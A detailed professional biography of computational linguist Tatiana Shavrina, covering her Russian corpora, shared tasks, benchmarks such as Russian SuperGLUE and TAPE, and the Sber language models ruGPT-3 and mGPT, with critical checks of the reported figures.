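# Tatiana Shavrina: a professional biography

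## Who is Tatiana Shavrina, and how did she move from linguistics to machine learning?

Tatiana Shavrina is a computational linguist, someone who uses programs to study language and builds programs that handle it. She began with Russian corpora, which are large, organised collections of texts. Later she led teams at Sber, a Russian bank, and at AIRI, a Moscow research institute. Those teams built language models (programs trained on text to predict words, which can then generate or analyse text) and tested what they could do. She has since worked at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, and now researches AI agents at FAIR, Meta's research group. The computer science bibliography dblp lists her as a co-author of a 2025 paper on AI research agents, which are language models that use tools to propose ideas, write code and run experiments.

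Shavrina lists the dates of her studies and of every position up to 2021 on her web page. The date for Snap comes from The Org, a website of company staff profiles.

| Years | Post or course of study |
|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | Linguist, Russian National Corpus |
| 2012–2016 | Bachelor's degree in theoretical and applied linguistics, Moscow State University |
| from 2013 | Linguist and project coordinator, General Internet-Corpus of Russian |
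| 2016–2018 | Master's degree in computational linguistics, Higher School of Economics (HSE), Moscow |
| 2017–2018 | Data scientist, 1C |
| from 2018 | Research lead in language and multimodality, Sber |
| 2018–2021 | Doctoral study in computational linguistics, HSE |
| from 2021 | Research project director, AIRI |
| from 2023 | Machine-learning engineer, Snap |

The periods in these rows overlap a good deal. According to these dates, she was working on the Russian National Corpus a year before she began her first degree, and she joined Sber the year she started her doctorate.

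Sber, formerly Sberbank, is Russia's largest bank and also runs a large technology business. SberDevices is its subsidiary for smart speakers, televisions and voice assistants. AIRI, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that opened in Moscow in 2021. *Methods of computational linguistics in the evaluation of artificial intelligence systems* (Shavrina, 2021) lists her affiliations as HSE, AIRI, SberDevices and the Kharkevich Institute, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Her own page does not include the Kharkevich Institute among her posts. A speaker's biography on Underline, which hosts conference talks, adds that she taught at HSE.

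Her dissertation is titled *Лингвистическая интерпретация и оценка векторных моделей слов русского языка* ("Linguistic interpretation and evaluation of vector models of Russian words"). The catalogue entry for Maria Tikhonova's thesis on evaluating language models, *Методы оценивания языковых моделей в задачах понимания естественного языка*, includes it in a list of related works, with the year 2022 and the degree of candidate of sciences (the Russian counterpart of a PhD). Neither that list nor Shavrina's page gives the date of the defence.

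### Corpora for people to search

Shavrina had her first post at the Russian National Corpus, where linguists look up examples of a word to learn how Russians use it and how long they have done so. The corpus now holds more than four million texts and almost one and a half billion words, from novels and newspapers to private letters and transcripts of conversation. Its compilers include texts with misprints and nonstandard language because they want a record of how people write and speak.

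Such a reader most needs reliable grammatical information, which takes human labour to produce. According to the Russian National Corpus' *Syntactic Corpus*, a program called ETAP first works out the form of each word in the corpus's syntactically annotated part and draws a tree of the relations between the words of each sentence. Expert linguists then check and correct the trees. Shavrina's page lists her job there only as "linguist", so her share in this work is unknown.

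In 2013, Shavrina joined the General Internet-Corpus of Russian, a collection of text from the web. Her survey *An exhaustive list of open-source corpora for Russian* (Shavrina, 2018) describes it as a corpus of LiveJournal, a blogging site, and VKontakte, a social network. People on these sites write quickly and misspell a lot. Programs built for edited prose handle such text poorly, and Shavrina's first publications deal with this problem.

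### Social media and the shared tasks

Morphological tagging marks each word in a corpus with its part of speech and grammatical form, so that users can search for, say, all the verbs in the past tense. Russian is hard to tag because one spelling often covers several forms. For example, *стали* can mean "they became" or "of steel", depending on the sentence. In 2016 Shavrina, S. A. Sharov, V. P. Selegey and D. Selegey presented a study of automatic tagging for corpora of Russian social media at Dialogue, the main Russian conference on computational linguistics. According to its title in the RusVectores index of Russian papers, the study covered both training a tagger on such text and measuring its quality. The affiliations listed in the index include Moscow State University, the University of Leeds and the software company ABBYY.

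Soon most of her work was measuring quality through shared tasks, which are open competitions where teams solve the same problem on the same data. The organisers release some examples with the right answers, then score every team's program on other examples they kept back. Without shared tasks, each group reports its accuracy on texts it chose itself, so nobody can compare the results.

The first one with her name on it was SpellRuEval in 2016, also the first competition in automatic spelling correction for Russian. According to Shavrina's list of corpora, its training set was 10,000 sentences with errors from the General Internet-Corpus, so her job there and the competition benefited each other. MorphoRuEval, which had eight authors, followed in 2017 and dealt with morphological tagging. The organisers combined data from separate projects: 1.2 million words from the open part of the Russian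 National Corpus, a million from the General Internet-Corpus, two smaller annotated collections, and some 360 million words of plain text from blogs, social networks and an online library.

AGRR-2019 addressed a narrower problem, gapping, which is a kind of ellipsis, the omission of words that the reader can supply. In "Anna ordered coffee, and Pavel tea", the second half has lost its verb, so a program that draws a tree of the sentence has nothing to attach "Pavel" and "tea" to. Maria Ponomareva, Kira Droganova, Ivan Smurov and Shavrina assembled 7,500 sentences with gapping and 15,000 without, drawn from news, fiction, social media and technical writing. The sentences without gapping matter as much as the others, because a program trained only on gapped sentences would learn to find a missing verb everywhere.

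Shavrina, by then at Sber, worked on GramEval 2020 with Olga Lyashevskaya, I. V. Trofimov and N. A. Vlasova. Entrants had to produce a full grammatical analysis covering both word forms and sentence trees. The test texts came from social media, Wikipedia, news, fiction and poetry. A parser that does well on news may do poorly on other kinds of text, and testing across genres reveals this.

According to her Underline biography, Shavrina is "a shared task enthusiast" who has organised five evaluation tracks. The four above and the 2019 AI Journey competition, in which programs took a Russian school-leaving exam, bring the total to five. A benchmark also compares models on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, but it has no closing date, so anyone can use it at any time. Her team at Sber released one, Russian SuperGLUE, in 2020.

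### Taiga, a corpus for training programs

By 2017 several Russian corpora held more than a billion words. In the Taiga documentation, Shavrina and her colleagues argued that all of them had the same defect, which was that users could search the texts but not download them. Engineers need the whole collection on disk to train a program on it, but the documentation argues that linguists suffer as well. Suppose a search shows that a word occurs forty times per million. Whether that is a lot depends on how much of the corpus is fiction, how much is news and how common comparable words are, and the user can't see any of this through a search window. Researchers end up comparing several corpora by hand or, "more often and worse", relying on intuition.

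Shavrina and Shapovalova (2017), in *To the Methodology of Corpus Construction for Machine Learning*, therefore proposed Taiga, a corpus intended primarily for machine learning and secondarily for linguistic search. The documentation lists five principles. The data should be open, large (more than ten million words, a modest minimum even then) and clean, and should cover the variation in the language. The fifth principle, "solvability in a given metric", sets Taiga apart by requiring every text to come with the information needed for a specific task.

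The team therefore looked for websites whose editors or users had already supplied the answers a program would have to learn, so it didn't have to pay anyone to label the texts. Editors at the popular science magazine N+1 give each article a difficulty score, so its articles can train a program to judge how hard a text is. News items with topic tags can train programs to sort texts by subject, and film subtitles can train chatbots. Social media profiles with an author's age, gender and city can train programs to guess who wrote an anonymous text.

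The next step was to collect and clean the texts. According to the documentation, every developer who wants web text downloads the same sites, strips out the same clutter and deletes the same duplicates. Taiga was meant to do this once for everyone. The documentation also calls for as few errors as possible, though it sets no numerical limit, and for clean boundaries between segments, so that users can extract a single genre or work out the balance between genres.

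Each text then received metadata, which for an amateur poem included the genre, title, author, date and time of publication, the number of poems the author had posted and the number of people who had read the poem. Grammatical tags came from UDPipe, a free program that splits text into words, identifies their forms and maps the grammatical links between them. Its output follows Universal Dependencies, an international scheme for describing the grammar of different languages in the same terms.

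No linguist checked UDPipe's output for Taiga, and the corpus was too large for any team to do so. Universal Dependencies' *UD Russian Taiga* documents a later project at HSE, whose contributors took samples from Taiga and from the MorphoRuEval and GramEval collections, ran UDPipe over them and corrected the results by hand at every level. They now have about 122,000 sentences, or 1.76 million tokens (words and punctuation marks), which is well under a thousandth of Taiga's size. Some wrong tags do little harm when training a language model, since the model learns from the words themselves, but they can spoil a grammarian's count of a rare construction.

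The last step was to release Taiga under a licence that lets anyone download it, alter it and publish the result, provided they give credit and use the same licence. Its makers deliberately left out a search interface.

Taiga grew quickly, from 480 million words in the early documentation to about five billion on the project's website. According to Shavrina and Kurmachova, who run that website, 77 per cent of the words come from literary magazines, 19 per cent from amateur verse and 2 per cent from news. The principle of covering variation applied within each source, and the corpus as a whole is far from a cross-section of modern Russian. Training a model on all of it would expose it to far more poetry than most Russians read. This hardly matters to someone who wants only the news or only the subtitles, because the segments can be used separately.

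On her own page, Shavrina calls herself the "sole creator" of Taiga. The project's website lists two creators, Shavrina and Yana Kurmachova, supervised by Olga Lyashevskaya, and the founding paper has O. Shapovalova as co-author. Universal Dependencies credits the corpus to students on HSE's master's programme in computational linguistics, with particular thanks to Shavrina. She was clearly the central figure, since hers is the one name that recurs in every account, but "sole" is hard to reconcile with the project's own credits.

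Omnia Russica, which she dates to 2018, went further in the same direction. According to Taiga's *Want more data in Russian?* announcement, it combines Taiga with Wikipedia, Aranea (a large corpus of Russian web pages) and Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), for a total of 33 billion words. Shavrina warned in her list of corpora that the Russian part of Common Crawl contains duplicates and that the sources and dates of its pages are unclear. Such details about its texts were most of what made Taiga useful for particular tasks. Giving them up for more text made sense for training a general language model, which needs volume more than labels.

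### Word vectors, and the linguist among engineers

Shavrina's year at 1C, a Russian company best known for accounting and business software, was her first job outside corpus projects. She lists her role as data scientist, and The Org adds "NLP engineer". NLP, or natural language processing, is the engineering side of computational linguistics. There is no public record of what she built there. In her introduction to the August 2018 list of open corpora, she explains that as an NLP engineer she kept coming across useful collections that few people knew about.

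Her doctoral subject, word vectors, lies between linguistics and machine learning. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Programs such as word2vec compute it from the words that occur nearby in a corpus, so words with similar surroundings get similar numbers and become "neighbours". Engineers mostly used the vectors as a component and judged them by whether the finished product worked. In *Word Vector Models as an Object of Linguistic Research*, Shavrina (2019) proposed studying them as a linguist would, as a condensed record of all the contexts in a corpus. In a model trained on news, for instance, the neighbours of the Moscow metro station Shabolovskaya include a nearby station and the name of its line.

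The paper's main measure is stability, the share of a word's nearest neighbours that appear in every one of several models trained on different corpora. Shavrina first tried this on the Swadesh list, some 200 basic words (for relatives, animals, numbers and the like) that linguists consider especially slow to change. Of these, 173 in Russian and 160 in English occurred in all the models. Their neighbours were more stable than those of random words from the 2,000 most frequent, which were in turn more stable than those of words picked from the whole vocabulary.

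The second gap is large, but the first is slight. For 100 neighbours, the paper reports a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this big arising by chance) of 0.043 for English and 0.053 for Russian, on either side of the usual threshold of 0.05. There is also something wrong with these figures, because their digits are identical from the third decimal place to the seventeenth, which two different samples would not produce. Presumably someone made a copying error. The analysis needs to be rerun before anyone relies on the claim that basic vocabulary is more stable than vocabulary that is merely frequent.

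She then ranked all the words the models shared by how stable their neighbours were from model to model. Words for personal qualities, emotions, nationalities and professions came out near the top, along with place names and adjectives such as "three-day". Surnames came last, with no stable neighbours. Even *неприязнь* ("hostility"), the highest of her Russian examples, kept only 31 per cent of its 100 neighbours. She cautions that she named the groups after looking at the list, so the ranking does not show that words for professions in general are stable.

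In a last experiment, Shavrina tested whether the vectors preserve relations of meaning that linguists have already recorded. She took more than 300,000 related pairs from RuWordNet, a database of Russian words, and checked how often one member of a pair appeared among the other's 100 nearest neighbours. The model trained on Aranea, the largest of the corpora, did best on most relations, but it recovered only 49 per cent of antonyms and 20 per cent of the links from a word to its broader category. The regularities shown in the original word2vec papers, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", did not extend to most of the vocabulary. She acknowledges that the test may be too crude for hierarchical relations, because closeness between vectors does not necessarily express them.

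On her blog, Shavrina introduces herself as "a fascinated linguist who has moved to data science" and promises to discuss mistakes in language software that "could be obvious to linguists (if they would read the code)". The remark in parentheses criticizes her fellow linguists. She and her colleagues had already criticized corpus linguists in the Taiga documentation for trusting numbers they could not inspect, and the word-vector paper criticized engineers for judging their models so indirectly. By 2021, Shavrina was arguing in *Voprosy Jazykoznanija*, a Russian linguistics journal, that bringing the two fields closer together could fill gaps in how people train and evaluate AI systems, with linguistic tests as the main tool.

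## How did her teams at Sber test what Russian language models can do?

Russian pupils take the Unified State Exam at the end of school. In 2019 Shavrina and her colleagues at Sber used its Russian-language paper as the test in AI Journey, the last of the five competitions mentioned above. According to *Humans Keep It One Hundred* (Shavrina, Emelyanov and colleagues, 2020), the exam has 26 short tasks on stress, spelling, grammar, punctuation, style and comprehension, followed by an essay of at least 150 words on an extract from fiction. Official tables convert the raw mark into a score out of 100. A pupil needs 24 points for the school certificate and 36 to apply to university, and the average is 68.

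Past papers are widely available online, so a program could have memorised them. Experts from HSE therefore wrote 60 new papers. Scores on half of them determined the public leaderboard during the contest, and scores on the other half decided the winners. The programs had no internet access while they ran. Three experts marked each essay independently, and a fourth was called in if they disagreed widely. Essays that were less than 60 per cent original got zero.

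The organisers' entry scored 30, enough for the certificate but not for university. The 98 teams sent in 2,355 submissions. A solution combining the best models, which is not credited to any single entrant, scored 69, one point above the average pupil.

The organisers' entry identified which of the 27 types of question it faced, then ran a separate script for that type. The best teams also handled each type separately, looking up word stress in dictionaries and using rules for much of the spelling. For one task on whether to write a word separately, a team used BERT, a language model from Google, and made no mistakes on the final papers. For the essay, the organisers' program picked a stock opening to suit the topic, added the extract's most important sentences and let a small language model trained on school essays continue the text. Because these systems were built around the exam's question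 types, a score of 69 points is weaker evidence of wider ability than it would be for a pupil.

### Nine tasks for one model

Shavrina, Fenogenova and colleagues built Russian SuperGLUE to compare general-purpose models across many tasks (*RussianSuperGLUE*, 2020). They followed the design of SuperGLUE, an English benchmark, translating three of its datasets and making the others from Russian sources, including Shavrina's corpus Taiga. The table gives the first scores, out of 100, for people and for RuBERT, a version of BERT trained on Russian news and Wikipedia. Where a task has two measures, the figure is their average.

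| Task | Type | What the program must do | People | RuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDiRus | Diagnostics | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, over a range of grammatical and logical features | 63 | 19 |
| TERRa | Inference | Decide whether a statement follows from a text | 92 | 64 |
| RCB | Inference | Decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither | 69 | 45 |
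| RUSSE | Common sense | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 75 | 89 |
| PARus | Common sense | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event | 98 | 61 |
| RWSD | Reasoning | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 84 | 68 |
| MuSeRC | Reading | Judge answers to questions that draw on several sentences | 61 | 46 |
| RuCoS | Reading | Fill in the name missing from a sentence about a news story | 93 | 25 |
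| DaNetQA | World knowledge | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia paragraph | 88 | 75 |
| **Average** | | | **80** | **55** |

An item from RWSD reads, in translation, "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large." The program has to determine whether "it" refers to the suitcase. The right answer is no, but changing "large" to "small" makes it yes. Both nouns are masculine in Russian, so the pronoun's gender doesn't help, and both versions of the sentence have the same structure. Answering correctly requires knowing that big things don't fit into small ones.

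The human baseline, the score people get on the same tasks, came from workers on Toloka, a Russian crowdsourcing site. After workers passed a short training round, three to five of them answered each item, and the majority answer counted. The team mixed in control questions and threw out the work of anyone who did badly on them.

RuBERT averaged 54.6 and a multilingual BERT 54.2, against 80.2 for people. A much simpler program, which weights words by how rare they are and doesn't use their order, scored 46.1, so the neural networks led it by only about eight points. The score of 19 on LiDiRus is better than it looks, because that test is scored by correlation, and pure guessing would get about zero.

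LiDiRus is a translation of an English test, so the team also tested the same multilingual model on both versions. It did slightly better in English (a correlation of 0.20, against 0.15 in Russian). It handled ellipsis and prepositional phrases better in English, and some logical categories better in Russian. Shavrina and colleagues suggested that BERT's settings might suit English syntax. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one model with weak scores in both languages, and the team conceded that the syntactic categories had been chosen with English in mind.

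Four of her nine co-authors on this benchmark worked with her on most of the work that followed. Alena Fenogenova and Vladislav Mikhailov, then both at Sber, made the two reading tasks with Denis Shevelev. Ekaterina Artemova, then at HSE, worked on DaNetQA with Fenogenova, Shavrina and others. Valentin Malykh, who was at a Huawei research laboratory, later wrote with Shavrina about how benchmark scores are added up. Their later papers list Malykh at Huawei and Kazan Federal University in 2021 and Fenogenova at SberDevices in 2022. In early 2023 Mikhailov was at HSE and SaluteDevices, and Artemova was at LMU Munich.

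### A second version, and its critics

RuBERT scored 89 on RUSSE, well above the human score of 75, which was an early sign of a problem with the test. Another model, mBART, then scored almost 99. In *Russian SuperGLUE 1.1*, Fenogenova, Tikhonova and colleagues (2021) suspected a leak because the test items came from a dataset that was already public. They wrote a new test set of 18,892 items from recent news, on which people scored 80.5 and the best model scored 72.9.

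DaNetQA had a different fault in that four out of five answers were "yes", so a program could score 80 per cent by always answering "yes". The team enlarged the dataset, balanced the answers and tested people and models again. People scored about 91, while no single model scored above 66. The new version of the benchmark also had roughly twice as many validation and test items for RuCoS, over 300 more training items for MuSeRC, and fewer typing errors in both.

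Tatyana Iazykova, Olga Bystrova, Denis Kapelyushnik and Andrey Kutuzov, one of whom worked at Sberbank herself, thought these repairs didn't go far enough. In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks* (2021), they tried to score well on the new version 1.1 without any machine learning. They read through the training data looking for accidental patterns and turned them into rules. For example, they answered no to any DaNetQA question that began "Is it true", and they said that the statement followed from any TERRa text longer than 32 words. Where no rule applied, they gave the most common answer.

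The rules averaged 46.8, the same as ruGPT-3 Medium, one of Sber's own models, and not far below RuBERT's 52.1. On the newly rebuilt DaNetQA, they scored 64.2, ahead of RuBERT and every ruGPT-3 model. Some of the paper's supporting figures need checking. For example, the shares of questions covered by five rules about how a question begins add up to 115 per cent, though no question begins in two ways. The scores are not in doubt, because they came from the benchmark's website, which keeps the correct answers hidden.

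RWSD, the task with the trophy and the suitcase, came out worst. In its test set, 67 per cent of the answers are "no". Half the models on the leaderboard scored exactly 66.9, the score a program gets by always answering "no", and the rest scored lower.

Iazykova and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching patterns too, though they admitted having no direct proof. Two systems can reach the same score by different routes, so proving it would require comparing the systems' answers item by item, which the researchers left for later. Their simple rules also failed on three tasks, including RuCoS, where they scored 26 against the best system's 92, and PARus, where they did no better than chance. Those three tasks did measure something that simple rules lack. On the other tasks, a score in the forties or fifties was no evidence of understanding. The researchers asked for more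 varied data and for official baselines that show how well blind guessing scores.

The rule-based entry ranked ninth on the leaderboard that Fenogenova and colleagues published. People came first with 81.1, followed by an ensemble called Golden Transformer with 67.9. The best single model scored 53.5. In English, the best model had already passed people, 90.4 to 89.8. The team was not very impressed and attributed such results to "a completely mechanical approach" of training on huge corpora and then on examples of each task.

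Yet in her *Voprosy Jazykoznanija* article later that year, Shavrina gave two reasons for relying on language tests: text is the most affordable material for training such systems, and it varies enough to express almost any intellectual task. These are good practical reasons, but they don't address the problem of shortcuts, since a model can solve a written task by counting words.

### Speed and memory

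A leaderboard that ranks only by correct answers favours the biggest model, however much memory and time it needs. MOROCCO, short for "model resource comparison", also measures memory use and speed. Malykh was its first author, and Shavrina, Mikhailov and Artemova were among the co-authors. An entrant packs a model into a container, a self-contained software bundle, and the organisers run it on a fixed machine with one graphics card. They record its peak memory use on a single item. To measure speed, they time it on 2,000 items, subtract its start-up time, and divide the number of items by the remaining time. They repeat each measurement five times and take the median.

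RuBERT needed 2.4 gigabytes of memory and processed 297 TERRa items a second. The large ruGPT-3 needed 7.5 gigabytes, processed 61 items a second and had a slightly lower overall score. From such results, Fenogenova and colleagues concluded that nobody working in Russian had to choose between quality and speed, because the best models were also the fastest. Their table supports this only for the lower-ranked models, since it has no speed or memory figures for the top three systems, which include Golden Transformer.

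### Averages and votes

Russian SuperGLUE, like the English benchmark it is based on, ranks systems by the arithmetic mean of their task scores. In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) argued that this method is wrong because the tasks differ in difficulty, age and size (one SuperGLUE test has 146 items and another 10,000), and because a very good result on one task can hide a very bad result on another.

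They proposed the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, or the harmonic mean, which divides *n* by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. Suppose one system scores 90, 90 and 30 on three tasks, and a second scores 68 on all three. The arithmetic mean puts the first ahead, 70 to 68. But the first system's score of 30 pulls its geometric mean down to 62.4 and its harmonic mean down to 54, while the second system stays at 68 on both.

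Shavrina and Malykh recalculated four leaderboards as they stood in May 2021. Two didn't change, but humans rose from 16th place to first on GLUE and from third to first on its successor, SuperGLUE. They concluded that models had not reached human level after all.

The SuperGLUE result doesn't hold up, at least not for the reason they gave. The order changed because they added tasks, not because they changed the mean. Their arithmetic means (89.8 for people and 90.3 for DeBERTa, the leading model) cover eight tasks, while their geometric means (88.7 and 87.6) cover those eight plus two diagnostic sets on which people do much better. People also lead on the arithmetic mean over all ten tasks, 89.4 to 88.3, and DeBERTa also leads on the geometric mean over the original eight, 89.9 to 89.1. Something similar probably happened on GLUE, where DeBERTa beats people on either mean over the eight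 columns of scores the paper prints.

The general argument still holds despite this, but Shavrina and Malykh acknowledged that a geometric mean doesn't work when a score is zero or negative. Golden Transformer, the top system on Russian SuperGLUE, scored zero on LiDiRus, so its geometric mean would be zero and it would fall to the bottom of the ranking.

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022), a later project, stopped using averages altogether. Shavrina was the sixth of its eight authors, and Artemova the last. Each task is treated as a voter that ranks the systems from best to worst, and an election rule combines the rankings. The paper offers eight rules. Under plurality, the system with the most first places wins. Under the Borda rule, a system earns a point for every rival it beats on each task. A Condorcet winner beats every other system on more tasks than it loses to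 that system. One advantage of this approach is that it avoids adding up different kinds of quantities, such as accuracy and memory use.

Voting doesn't account for the size of a lead. In the example above, the system with 90, 90 and 30 wins two of the three tasks, so it ranks first under any of these rules, which undoes the reform Shavrina had proposed with Malykh. Users who can't tolerate one terrible result need the geometric mean or a minimum score for each task.

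Rofin and colleagues tried their rules on the English leaderboards. On GLUE, all the rules they compared kept the same winner, but humans rose by as many as 13 places. On SuperGLUE, three of the five rules picked a different winner from the arithmetic mean. Plurality left 25 of the 30 GLUE systems tied with another. The Borda rule produced no ties, but adding new systems often reversed the order of two already on the list, which never happens with a mean.

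### TAPE and the ethics questions

By 2022 some systems matched people on several of the Russian SuperGLUE tasks, and the team wanted harder ones. *TAPE* (Taktasheva, Shavrina and colleagues, 2022) introduced six new datasets for few-shot testing, in which a model sees only a few solved examples in its prompt and gets no further training. The tests used zero, one, four or eight examples.

Two of the datasets contain school science questions, and one has questions from a quiz show. A fourth has questions that require two steps. For example, to name the continent of the country where Johannes Block was a citizen, a model must first identify the country as Germany. The fifth, like RWSD, has ambiguous pronouns, but the team found its sentences by searching the Russian National Corpus for eleven constructions that can be read in two ways.

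The sixth, on ethics, was the first of its kind in Russian. The team listed words such as "kill" and "give", added their synonyms, and pulled short passages containing them from the news and fiction in Taiga. Toloka workers answered five yes/no questions about each passage, and the majority of three to five votes became the label. For the first ethics task, they said whether the passage concerned good or cruel intentions, law or custom, things society approves or disapproves of, justice, and gains or losses. For the second, they said whether the characters behaved well in these respects.

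In one passage, a hundred-year-old woman gives a small child home-made biscuits for helping her across a busy road. According to the instructions, the passage concerns intentions, justice and gains, but has nothing to do with law or social approval. The characters still act lawfully and in a way that society approves of, so all five answers for the second task are "yes". A careful reader could reasonably disagree.

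When people took the finished test, they matched the labels of the first task 52.9 per cent of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. A simple word-based classifier got 68.6 per cent by always answering "no", since only about 31 per cent of the labels are "yes". People did better on F1, a measure that gives no credit for always answering "no", but they scored only 51 out of 100. Taktasheva and colleagues accept that these judgments are subjective and that norms change, and they recommend repeating the survey over the years. With so little agreement, a model's score on this task shows how well it predicts the answers of one group of crowd workers, and is a poor guide to whether it can tell right from wrong. On the second task, people matched the labels 67.6 per cent of the time.

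On the other datasets, people were far ahead. Over all the tasks, people averaged an F1 score of 78, while the best of three ruGPT-3 models averaged 29. On the quiz and the two-step questions, the models scored about one point or less, while people scored 72 and 93. The largest model had 760 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which was small even then, so the gap is little evidence about later models. Strict scoring also widened the gap, because an answer could be marked wrong for its wording.

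TAPE also tests how much altering a question affects a model's answers. A program adds typing errors, replaces words with emojis, deletes or swaps words, translates the text into English and back, or inserts distracting material. It leaves names unchanged where the answer depends on them, and a filter checks that the meaning stays close to the original. The team then counted how many correct answers changed.

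Typing errors changed between 50 and 62 per cent of the models' correct answers on the science questions, while translating the questions into another language and back changed only about a fifth. Distractions did less harm as the models saw more examples. When the largest model saw eight examples, distractions changed 2.7 per cent of its correct answers and typing errors changed 62 per cent. Some of this fragility arises because the models were weak, though. They chose the right answer out of four in only 34 to 42 per cent of cases, so many of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which change easily.

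## Which language models did she help to build, and for which languages?

Shavrina says on her page that she was the team leader of three Sber model projects: ruGPT-3 (2021), ruDALL-E (2021) and mGPT (2022). Author lists and announcements support some of these claims better than others.

### ruGPT-3 and ruDALL-E

ruGPT-3 is a Russian counterpart of GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI presented in 2020. Both write a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and if the text so far is a question, a likely continuation is an answer.

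According to Sberbank's *Sber has released the Russian-language model GPT-3 Large with 760 million parameters*, a single professional graphics card would need about six months to train the smallest GPT-3, with 125 million parameters, and almost 500 years to train the largest, with 175 billion. Sberbank had a supercomputer with 1,200 of these cards, though other teams were using it too. Sberbank began with models of 350 million and 760 million parameters, the larger of which was less than half a per cent of the size of OpenAI's largest GPT-3.

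OpenAI's description of GPT-3 also omitted a detail about its attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Dense attention covers all the earlier tokens, while sparse attention covers only some and so needs less computing. OpenAI had mentioned alternating the two but did not give the exact sequence. Sberbank therefore trained one 760-million-parameter model with alternating layers and another with only dense layers, to measure how much accuracy the alternating design lost.

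According to the announcement, the training text was over 600 gigabytes, about nine tenths of it Russian, and included literature, news, Wikipedia, Shavrina's Omnia Russica and program code. *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of 450 gigabytes and lists Wikipedia, news, books and web pages, but no code. Some of the news and poetry came from Taiga. The two accounts may describe different versions. According to the later one, the models were trained on the text three times in sequences of 1,024 tokens and once in sequences of 2,048. Training the largest model took 16 days on 128 graphics cards. Sber released the models under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them.

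A department of SberDevices and the "AGI NLP team" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) at the bank's AI unit led the work. The AGI NLP team cleaned the data, removed duplicates and prepared the tests. Shavrina's profile on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists her as a member of that team. The announcement names no individuals. Her title makes sense if she led the AGI NLP team, but that team shared leadership of the project. She is the eleventh of 13 authors on the paper by Zmitrovich and colleagues.

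That paper covers 13 Russian models, including three versions of ruGPT-3. Some of the others, such as ruBERT, read a whole passage and fill in hidden words. FRED-T5, which reads one text and writes another, scored highest on Russian SuperGLUE, at 75.2, compared with 81.1 for people. The largest ruGPT-3 scored 50.5, but the comparison is unfair because the team trained FRED-T5 further on the benchmark's tasks, but not ruGPT-3. On RWSD, all but one of the models in the paper still scored the same as they would have by always answering "no".

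Sber used the 760-million-parameter version of ruGPT-3 for Joy and Athena, two of the three personalities of its voice assistant, as reported in *Sber Switches Salute Voice Assistants to Russian GPT-3 Model* (2021). Joy already used an earlier model for conversation, with fixed rules for the most sensitive questions and a separate model for deflecting provocative ones. According to the Russian benchmark site MERA, Sber later trained the first version of GigaChat using ruGPT-3.5, a successor with 13 billion parameters. GigaChat has since replaced all these models.

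ruDALL-E generates pictures from descriptions in Russian. Shavrina's claim to have led it rests on her own page, which describes the model as open source. There is some related work under her name. The csauthors bibliography, on its page *Tatiana Shavrina*, includes a 2022 technical report on RuCLIP, a Russian model that matches pictures with captions.

### mGPT

mGPT applies the GPT-3 design to 61 languages. Its authors, Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues (2022), in *mGPT*, trained one version with 1.3 billion parameters and another with 13 billion. Shavrina is the last of the six, a position that often goes to the person who supervised the work, so the author list fits her claim to have led the team.

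The team wanted to narrow the gap between languages with plenty of digital text and low-resource languages, which have little. Most multilingual models of the time neglected the smaller languages of Russia and its neighbours. mGPT includes Bashkir, Buryat, Chuvash, Kalmyk, Ossetian, Tatar, Tuvan and Yakut, as well as Armenian, Kazakh, Kyrgyz, Tajik and other official languages of the former Soviet republics. The team also expected text in one language to improve the model's performance in related ones, so that Turkish text might improve its Tatar. They balanced the corpus by language family for this reason and reported that it worked, but the paper has no comparison with an unbalanced corpus.

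The paper counts 25 language families, but it treats Slavic, Germanic and other branches of Indo-European as separate families and divides Turkic into four. The usual classification gives 15, including Basque, which has no known relatives.

All 600 gigabytes of text came from Wikipedia and C4, a large collection of web pages. After removing duplicates, the team compressed each document to see how much it shrank. They threw out documents that hardly shrank, which tend to be fragments of code, and those that shrank more than eightfold, which repeat themselves. Then they trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia articles from ordinary web pages and used it to pick out the better pages. The larger model took 22 days to train on 512 graphics cards.

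The basic test of such a model is perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts a text it has not seen. For a text of *n* tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to picking among ten equally likely tokens at each step. The larger mGPT scored between 2 and 10 for most of its languages and above 10 for only seven.

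These scores are a poor guide to which languages the model handles best. A rare language's words usually break into more tokens, and the last pieces of a word are easy to predict from the first, which lowers the perplexity. Shliazhko and colleagues found no significant link between performance and the amount of text in a language (p-values of 0.14 and 0.31 for the two models), although they also write that performance depends on it.

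The team's task-specific tests covered 33 languages in total. The main comparison was with XGLM, a 30-language model that Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021) at Meta AI presented in *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*. The table compares the larger mGPT with the 7.5-billion-parameter XGLM. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over languages, and "four" means the prompt contained four solved examples.

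| Task | Guessing | mGPT, none | XGLM, none | mGPT, four | XGLM, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous pronouns | 50 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 50 | 51.5 | 50.1 | 51.6 | 45.3 |
| Cause and effect | 50 | 58.2 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 61.4 |
| Inference (three answers) | 33 | 42.6 | 44.7 | 41.4 | 40.1 |
| Hate speech | 50 | 53.1 | 50.1 | 51.5 | 51.8 |

mGPT was ahead on four of the five tasks without examples, and XGLM on three of the five with them. Both stayed close to guessing on paraphrases and hate speech, so being ahead there means little. The smaller mGPT roughly matched an XGLM of 1.7 billion parameters while covering twice as many languages, which is the better argument for the project.

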